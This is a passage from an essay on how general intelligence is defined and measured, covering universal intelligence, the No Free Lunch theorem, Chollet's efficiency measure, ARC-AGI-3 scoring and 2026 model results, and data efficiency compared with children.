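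Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real agent, partly because it is an infinite sum, but more fundamentally because it depends on $K$. To prove that a program is the shortest that describes an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will stop. Any program we find that describes the environment gives an upper limit on $K$, but in general we cannot know that no shorter one exists. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes $\Upsilon$ as "only asymptotically computable", and any practical test has to estimate it.

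The ranking also depends on the choice of reference computer. On a computer with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 2 bits and the buttons 12. The chess program would then score 0.25 and the learner about 0.0002, which reverses the ranking. Changing the computer can alter the weights only by a limited factor, but that factor may be large. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the reference computer is simple, though they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Anyone who agrees would have to choose and justify other weights.

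No one knows where people would rank on this scale. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans would do well in very simple environments, but they note that much of the brain is set up to process signals from human senses. They also ask whether some learning algorithms might be close behind humans.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

A famous theorem seems to rule out general intelligence altogether. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set $X$ of candidate solutions and a finite set $Y$ of possible scores. A problem is a function $f$ that gives every candidate a score. A search algorithm $a$ picks a candidate, learns its score, and uses everything it has seen so far to pick another, never the same one twice. Let $d_m$ be the sequence of scores it has seen after $m$ picks. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

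$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum covers every possible function from $X$ to $Y$. If all problems are equally likely, then, every algorithm has the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. No algorithm is better than another on average, by any criterion that depends only on the scores.

Three closed boxes illustrate the reason. Each may or may not contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. If you open the first box and find a coin, four arrangements remain. The second box has a coin in two of them, and so does the third. Whatever rule you use to choose the next box, your chance of finding a coin is one half, because the first box carries no information about the others.

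No algorithm can be the best on all possible problems. If one algorithm beats another on some of them, it must lose by the same total amount on the rest. Even random search does as well on average as any other method. Wolpert proved a similar result for learning from examples. Across all possible ways of sorting things into two classes, every learner gets an average of 50% right on cases it has not seen.

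These averages give every problem the same weight, and nearly all possible problems are noise. A short program can describe a sequence only if the sequence has some pattern, and sequences far outnumber short programs. At most one in 512 sequences of a given length has a description ten or more bits shorter than the sequence. The data that people care about have much more pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, showed that trained networks can compress the labels in real datasets far more than random labels could be compressed. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. Language models assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences even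 before training, when their weights were random.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible learner with a bias towards simple patterns can do well in many fields. Their experiments do not contradict the theorem, because the problems of our world are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready accept that real problems are not equally likely, but add that the existence of structure in these problems does not justify a particular algorithm unless the algorithm matches that structure. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether one learner matches enough of the world's structure.

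Universal intelligence avoids the theorem in a similar way, because its weights favour simple environments. Under those weights, some agents are better than others, and the best is called AIXI. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run.

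### Are humans specialists?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people are not general either. One of the co-authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a winner of the Turing Award. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world.
2. People learn very well within that range, but on many tasks outside it they can never reach a high level.
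3. Human intelligence is therefore specialised, and seems general to us because we do not notice what we cannot do.
4. A system with finite resources does better at a task when it concentrates on that task than when it spreads itself over many.
5. AI researchers should therefore give up generality as a goal and aim for fast adaptation to useful tasks.

They call the new goal "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. This is close to the researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but they refuse to call it general or tie it to human scores.

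The main example Goldfeder and colleagues give is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, but they argue that he is good only by comparison with other people, because programs that play far better are not especially hard to write. LeCun made the same point more crudely on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he attributed people's weakness at chess to memory, since they cannot keep track of enough branching sequences of moves.

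Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on the level people reach, but they are weak evidence about breadth. Legg and Hutter suggest a more informative test of breadth, which is to change the rules of chess. Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Echolocation, another of Goldfeder and colleagues' examples, is a better case of something outside our range. But some blind people learn to find their way by the echoes of tongue clicks, though much less precisely than a bat. People seem able to learn a little of a great many things, which is compatible with being poor at many of them.

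The claim about finite resources depends on how much tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues support it with the No Free Lunch theorem, which gives it little support for the reasons above. They also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each one approaches zero. That would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but learning arithmetic helps with both accounting and physics. Their practical evidence is better. Training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded because it was designed and trained for that one problem. They doubt that an AI that both predicted protein shapes and folded laundry would match a specialist at either task.

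They allow an exception for a system that contains specialised parts and sends each job to the right one. Some large language models already work this way, using only some of their weights for any given piece of text. But if a customer can give the same system either a protein or a shirt to fold, the system is general, however it is built. The advantages of specialisation may help engineers decide how to build such a system, but they don't show that it is impossible.

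Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that existing definitions of AGI are unworkable. They consider universal intelligence infeasible because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. They find human-based definitions inconsistent because these call a limited range of abilities "general", and they think OpenAI's definition is impossible to assess because the list of valuable jobs keeps growing. Their own goal may share this last problem. Testers can measure how fast a system learns one skill, but "any task humans can do" is also an endless list, and they do not specify what makes a task useful.

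The new name does little to weaken the worry about competition, because a machine that could quickly learn to beat people at anything they do would be more threatening than one that merely matched them.

### Brains as Turing machines

In response to LeCun's podcast remarks, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. In theory, he said, they can therefore learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. Elon Musk, whose companies also build AI models, posted that Hassabis was right.

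Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they have not confused the two, because humans lack both. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither argument helps much to compare humans with machines. A laptop running a chess program is also approximately a Turing machine, so almost every computer is general in Hassabis's sense. His claim is also about learning, but a machine that can run any program someone gives it may be unable to find the right program itself.

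The sliver argument has the opposite fault, because it makes everything count as specialised. A rule might give a yes or no answer for every possible set of replies to twenty yes-or-no questions. There are about a million sets of replies, so the number of such rules has more than 300,000 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern and can be learned only by memorising about a million separate answers. People cannot do that, but they rarely have any reason to. A superhuman adaptable intelligence also could not learn more than a tiny fraction of the rules, so this failure does not distinguish us from the machines that might compete with us.

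Hassabis's reply about chess seems stronger to me than his appeal to Turing machines. He said it was amazing that people could invent chess in the first place, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Those achievements are hard to reconcile with the idea that we do well only at what our ancestors needed. But thousands of specialists produced the 747 with the help of centuries of written knowledge, so it is better evidence for the breadth of humanity's collective abilities than for the breadth of any one person's.

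Hassabis and LeCun agreed more about the AI systems of the time. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and both men said that large language models were not a path to it, according to Fortune (2026).

### Were language models general in 2023?

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models were already general. Earlier AI systems did one job, or a fixed set that their engineers had chosen. Language models, they said, covered almost any topic, performed many kinds of task, could work with images and sound as well as text, used dozens of languages, and could follow instructions for tasks that were new to them. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People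 now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for any calculation.

The fifth way matters most to their case because a model that can learn a task from its context can take on any task a user can describe, not just those its designers had in mind. Critics such as Noam Chomsky object that the models work too differently from human minds. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that how a system was built should not matter if it passes a well-constructed test, and that critics should improve the test if it is too easy.

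The comparison with ENIAC is less convincing. A user either can or cannot program a computer for any calculation, whereas intelligence comes in degrees, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a yes-or-no answer. They also limit their claim to information tasks that people can pose in words and whose results someone can measure, which excludes physical tasks such as doing laundry. GPT-4 was very broad for a machine, but it received four zeros on the scorecard of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is more gaps than the essay suggests.

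Fluent conversation can hide such gaps. In March 2025, UC San Diego researchers reported that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people (Johnson, University of California). Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had warned against relying on such impressions, since people tend to assume that anyone who writes well is intelligent. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, rejected their conclusion within about a week. He recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, apparently thought in the 1960s that a summer's work could solve computer vision.

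### What "general" has to mean

To compare humans with machines, we have to give both the same set of tasks and decide what counts as success. One system is clearly more general than another if it succeeds at everything the other can do and at something else. Often neither system meets that condition. A language model can translate between dozens of languages, and a teenager can tidy a kitchen she has never seen before. Which is more general then depends on how much weight we give each task, just as the ranking of the learner and the chess program depended on the reference computer.

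We also have to say which humans we mean. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish what one educated adult can do from what humanity can do, since its members specialise in medicine, plumbing or chess. Specialists are usually the right comparison for judging whether AI could outcompete people, because an employer can hire a different person for each job.

The tasks that matter most to whether AI could outcompete humans are the ones by which people gain resources, work or control. These tasks are a very small part of what is computable. If LeCun is right that humans are specialists, it is easier for machines to match us, since they have to cover only our range.

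We must still decide whether "can do" includes what someone could learn to do. A nurse cannot draft a patent application this afternoon, but she could learn to do it well in a few years. Leading language models already cover more subjects than any one person if we count only present skills. Including what each could learn makes the nurse's range much wider, while the model's range then depends on how well it handles tasks its training did not prepare it for.

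## Adaptability: learning unfamiliar tasks, and how it is measured

A test of a nurse's current skills would not show whether she could learn to draft patents. To find out, someone would have to teach her and record how much practice she needed. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) similarly defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. It also introduced the first puzzles in the ARC-AGI series, which has become the best-known test of whether AI systems can learn something new.

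### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet starts from the fact that developers can buy skill. With unlimited training data or enough hand-written rules, a system can reach a high level at one task and still be helpless at the next. He therefore measures how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and its practice into new skills. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is

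$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right].$$

- $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on doing so.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning the sequence of situations and feedback the system gets in practice, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to $\theta_T$, so a learner that sometimes fails loses credit.
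- $P_T$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before practice begins.
- $E_{T,C}$ stands for experience, the relevant information that practice offers and the system does not yet have.
- $GD_{T,C}$ is generalisation difficulty, which measures how far the test departs from the practice.

The last three are ratios of program lengths. Let $K(s)$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of $s$, as in universal intelligence, and let $K(s \mid r)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it has $r$ to work from. Write $S$ for the shortest program that solves the task, $R$ for the shortest program that handles all the practice perfectly, $A_t$ for the state of the system at step $t$, and $d_t$ for the data it receives then. Then

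$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid R, A_0)}{K(S)}, \qquad P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid A_0)}{K(S)}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{K(S)}\sum_t \big[K(S \mid A_t) - K(S \mid A_t, d_t)\big].$$

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line, each labelled "true" or "false". During training, a learner sees that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it mislabels the test point at −0.1, which is "true". A learner that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, though its program is longer. Since the shorter rule is enough for training, a system that does well on the test must have kept information that it did not need in training.

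### Ten examples against ten thousand

Suppose the shortest solution to some task is 1,000 bits long. Systems A and B both reach the required skill, and both start with 200 of the relevant bits. A learns from ten examples, each supplying 80 bits it needed. B takes 10,000 examples because it has to see the same information repeatedly. On average, each example gives B two relevant bits it has not yet absorbed, for a total of 20,000 bits. The generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both, and the remaining factors equal 1.

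| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Score** | **0.40** | **0.02** | **0.10** |

A scores about 20 times as high as B, although B used a thousand times as many examples. The gap in scores is smaller than the gap in examples because experience is measured by the information in the examples, not their number. If B had learned everything it could from its first ten examples and the other 9,990 had only repeated them, the two systems would tie.

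System C also needs only ten examples, but its developer has trained it on thousands of similar tasks, so it starts with 800 of the 1,000 bits. A system's priors can only shorten the program it still has to find, so $GD$ cannot exceed $1 - P$, which is 0.2 for C. An observer who counted examples would rank C equal to A. To see the difference, the observer would have to know C's training tasks.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on $K$. Chollet offers the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests, not as the only correct definition of intelligence. Such tests should hold priors and experience roughly equal so that differences in efficiency show. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Oddly, a system that already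 knew how to do every useful task would score close to zero under the formula, because it would have nothing left to generalise to, even though it would still be useful to employers such as the freight insurer.

It is also unclear which part of a language model the formula should apply to. Chollet separates the learner from its product, so an algorithm that trains a network to play one game is the "intelligent system", and the trained network is only a "skill program". By that standard, a released model with frozen weights is a product. But the same model can also use its context to work out a strategy for an unfamiliar game. In that case, the strategy is the product, and the learner is the model together with whatever the harness stores for it. Much of the disagreement over ARC-AGI-3 is about how much the harness should store.

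### From puzzles to games

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows the solver about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid and draw the result exactly, including its size. To put people and machines on an equal footing, the tasks assume only what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic expectations about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that they think people are born with. The tasks use no words or learned symbols such as arrows. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

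This worked for several years. In 2020 the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), models that answer without reasoning first still do poorly. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the benchmark, credits OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 with the breakthrough. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but used several interacting rules per task. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with about 30 in the first set. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize.

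Some of that improvement probably came from preparation. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as plain numbers, and its prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also describes how a developer could exploit the format without seeing any hidden tasks. The developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, which would produce something like system C.

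Very small systems show how little general ability the early puzzles require. ARC Prize gave its 2025 paper award to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million weights that scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call it a general intelligence, so a score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 can't be evidence of general intelligence. CompressARC, which took third place, scored only 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1, but it trains on each puzzle alone, with no earlier data. It therefore starts with unusually little prior knowledge, and under Chollet's formula it might count as more intelligent than systems with higher scores.

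ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. To do well, the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

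The designers tried to rule out luck and repetition. They accepted a level only if random play would solve it less than once in 10,000 tries, with some leeway for the opening level. They also judged two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. This comparison is a practical stand-in for $K(s \mid r)$, since it measures how much a solution to one game shortens the solution to another.

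Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the foundation deliberately made these easier. Another 55 are semi-private and are used to test models that run on a company's own servers, where questions might leak. ARC Prize takes its official scores from these. The last 55 are fully private and are used in the competition.

### How the scoring works

To set a human standard, the foundation paid members of the public about $130 each for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, with no instructions and only one attempt. For each level, the baseline $h$ is the number of actions taken by the median player among those who completed it, or the slower of the two middle players if the number is even. If the AI system takes $a$ actions, its score for the level is

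$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

according to *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well, but the text of the same paper does not.) An unfinished level scores zero. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives an example in which the human baseline is 10 actions. An AI that also takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The last case is only theoretical in official tests, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number.

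Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels of which the system finishes the first $k$, the score is

$$G = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{1 + 2 + \dots + n},\ \frac{1\,S_1 + 2\,S_2 + \dots + n\,S_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}\right).$$

A system that finishes four levels out of five can therefore get at most 10/15, or 67%, however quickly it plays.

ARC Prize changed two parts of this method in April 2026. Until then, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could set an unfair standard, and that a single weak level ruined the score for an otherwise excellent game. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point and came before the summer's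 large gains, so they do not explain those gains.

ARC Prize also says that a score of 100% means the AI matched the human baseline on every level, which is no longer quite right. In a five-level game, a system that earns the maximum of 1.15 on each of the first four levels needs only 0.7 on the last to score 100%, which it can get with about 20% more actions than the baseline.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's published figures for the 25 public games total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. Alberto's claim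 in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90% does not fit these numbers.

The forum post *momom2's Shortform* called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. The criticism has some merit, because the foundation tested 414 candidate games on people, sent back those that too few could finish, and took its baseline only from the players who succeeded. Games chosen because humans can learn them cannot show that humans are better learners in general. But the same bias makes a high score by a machine more impressive, since nobody chose the games to suit machines.

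### The scores of 2026

At the launch in March, the best model scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. The main results in between came from different sets of games and different harnesses.

| Month | Model | Score | Games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Semi-private | Fixed prompt only |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private | ARC Prize's |
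| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Public | ARC Prize's |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public | OpenAI's |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Semi-private | Not stated |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Semi-private | Not stated |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1%, so the result does not depend on one company's methods. ARC Prize's results page does not list the harness used for GPT-6.2, but it gives GPT-6's score as 99.95%, which can only be the Provider Adapter figure, so GPT-6.2's score probably comes from a similar setup.

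Smaller models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%, although both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were only about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. Unless different harnesses explain most of that difference, the games in ARC-AGI-3 must require something that the puzzles in the earlier versions do not.

### How much should a model remember between moves?

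ARC Prize originally wanted no harness on its official leaderboard. A model received the board, its own previous replies, and an instruction to win the game it was playing. The foundation argued that a future AGI would not need a person to build special aids for each new kind of task. It had seen Opus 4.6 score 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University in a variant of one public game, TR87. The harness let the model run code on the record of its past moves. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without it.

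*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions from this. Models can perceive the boards well enough, and engineered harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. The second seems too strong, because the harness did carry over to TR87, even though its builders had worked with three other games and had seen neither TR87 nor BP35. The first is also open to dispute, since *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that how well systems play depends more on perception than on planning. The Duke result doesn't settle the matter, because code that rearranges past boards might help a model to see patterns as well as to plan. Difficulty does not explain the zero on BP35. Few people finished that game, but at least ten of the 14 who tried it completed six or more of its nine levels.

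In July OpenAI objected to the test itself. Its researchers had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple games. They found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which software summarises the conversation when it gets too long and continues from the summary. With both changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

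OpenAI ran this test on its own product and used the easier public games. The 38.3% is therefore not comparable with Opus 5's official 30.2%, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* presents it as a claim to have beaten that model. With ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, a rough estimate of its semi-private score would be 22%, below Opus 5's score.

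Chollet largely accepted the complaint about settings. He told critics that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" are still not allowed, but that general settings are fair if the developer did not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to every customer. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

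Many news reports compared that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which confuses the effect of a better model with that of a better memory. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. Under similar conditions, without the adapter, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large improvement.

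I think the adapter is the fairer way to compare Astra with people. The people tested in the San Francisco centre didn't have to forget every thought after each move and rely on notes, so a harness that imposes this on a model tests note-taking as well as learning. The Standard harness treats every model alike, while an adapter depends on what each company offers, so with adapters a difference between two models might reflect the engineering around them. The Standard harness is therefore better for ranking models than for deciding whether one can learn as well as a human.

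OpenAI's explanation may also be incomplete. According to The Next Web, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when testers turned its reasoning off. There would then have been little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from a fuller record of the game. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it also used 49% fewer tokens and finished nearly four times as fast with the adapter.

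### Does a perfect score show adaptability?

There is good evidence that Astra learns the games as it plays, rather than just trying keys until something works. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, and on average 51.7% fewer, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. By contrast, the two best entries in a 2025 trial competition mostly searched through possible actions and scored 12.6% and 6.7% on three hidden games.

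Counting actions does favour a machine that thinks a great deal before each one. The scoring ignores computation inside the model, so Astra can consider thousands of possibilities without lowering its score. The human players had limited time, and the foundation paid them for finishing games, not for using few actions. Chollet listed computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that a test could measure. In September, people were still more than ten times cheaper than Astra. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while a human participant cost about $15 per game attempted, plus the bonus for finishing. That advantage may not last, since prices for a given level of AI performance tend to fall.

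A more serious doubt is that Astra may have been trained on similar games. ARC-AGI-3 had been public for more than five months when Astra came out, long enough for a developer to build thousands of such games and train a model on them. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude systems trained this way, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. It designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, so a model cannot rely on memorised solutions, but it could still benefit from practice on the same general kind of game. No published evidence shows that OpenAI trained Astra in this way.

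A person who has played hundreds of video games will pick up a new one faster, and we would still say that she had learned it. The same applies to a model that has practiced. Chollet's formula depends on how much of each solution the model already had, and nobody outside OpenAI can estimate that for GPT-6 Astra. The scores show that the leading models can learn unfamiliar games of this kind in fewer moves than most people, but not that they would do equally well on something their developers had not thought of.

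In March, when the scores were still near zero, *ARC-AGI-3* proposed an explanation for this limit: reasoning models work well in a field if their training covered the relevant knowledge and a program can check their answers exactly, which lets reinforcement learning reward correct ones. Small grid games can meet both conditions, because a developer can generate unlimited games and a program can always detect when a level ends. The later scores are therefore compatible with the foundation's view. If the same models adapted just as quickly in fields where nobody can generate practice material or mark the results automatically, that would count against it.

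ARC Prize says that a saturated benchmark is not proof of AGI, ASCII.jp reports, because the games are a limited test in closed environments. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, one skill that people learn easily and a system cannot is enough to show that the system falls short, while success at one family of games leaves all other skills untested. Some readers may still suspect the foundation of changing its standard, because a few months earlier it had published its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Its position is consistent, provided it accepts that the dataset no longer shows this. Evidence that the leading systems still learn less well than people would have to come from some other task.

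Such tasks may not be hard to find, since an ARC-AGI-3 game is simpler than most jobs in several ways. Nothing changes while the player thinks, there are only a few kinds of action, and the game confirms each success by moving on to the next level. The player can also forget the game as soon as it ends. The freight insurer's clerk, by contrast, learned about the port because a supervisor noticed her mistake, and she had to remember the rule for months. On 22 November 2026, ARC Prize's results page still had columns for only three generations of the benchmark, and the leading models scored above 90% on all three.

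## Learning from little experience and building models of the world

GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people, but the score counted only the moves in those games and left out earlier training, which for a leading model runs to trillions of tokens. Data efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If learner A reaches that level after $n_A$ examples and learner B after $n_B$, A is $n_B/n_A$ times as data-efficient as B at that level. Data efficiency can be measured over a learner's whole history, whereas adaptability concerns a task the learner was not prepared for.

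### A child's words and a model's tokens

Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, counted about 12,000 words a day from adults near young American children. If that rate continued until a child's thirteenth birthday, the total would be

$$12{,}000 \times 365 \times 13 \approx 57 \text{ million words}.$$

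OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the size of their training text secret, but Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At roughly 0.7 words per token, that is

$$36 \text{ trillion} \times 0.7 \approx 25 \text{ trillion words},$$

or about 440,000 times as many. A child who heard 12,000 words a day would need more than five million years to hear them all.

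The child's total leaves out reading and talk with other children, so researchers often use a figure of 100 million words. The model still gets about 250,000 times as many. This ratio doesn't measure how efficiently the two learn, because they end up at different levels. Some of the extra text teaches the model things few thirteen-year-olds can do, such as explain contract law in Portuguese. A fair comparison has to measure how much data each needs to reach the same skill, or how skilled each becomes with the same amount of data.

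We do know that extra text brings a model rapidly diminishing returns. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained several hundred models of different sizes and fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is the average prediction error per token, $N$ the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ the error that no model could remove. They estimated $\beta$ at about 0.28. Halving the last term then takes $2^{1/0.28}$, or about 12, times as much text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the results in *Chinchilla Scaling* and put $\beta$ nearer 0.37, which brings the factor down to six or seven. At a factor of 12, a learner who needed six months of speech to get to some level would need six years for the next halving and about seventy for the one after.

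### Do people learn better, or start with more?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first. Bach makes a similar complaint about reading the whole internet. He told Musser that the system he has in mind would be "much more compact than us" yet learn and reason better.

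Neither man was reporting an experiment, and Sutskever was speaking about models that several generations have since replaced. Three replies to them are common.

A newborn brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so perhaps we should compare pre-training with evolution, and childhood with what a model does afterwards. But the genome limits how much information evolution could pass on. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, which makes six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up over a thousand times as much space. Evolution therefore cannot have given babies anything like an encyclopaedia, but it could have given them a very good way of learning, because even a short program can greatly reduce the amount of experience a learner needs.

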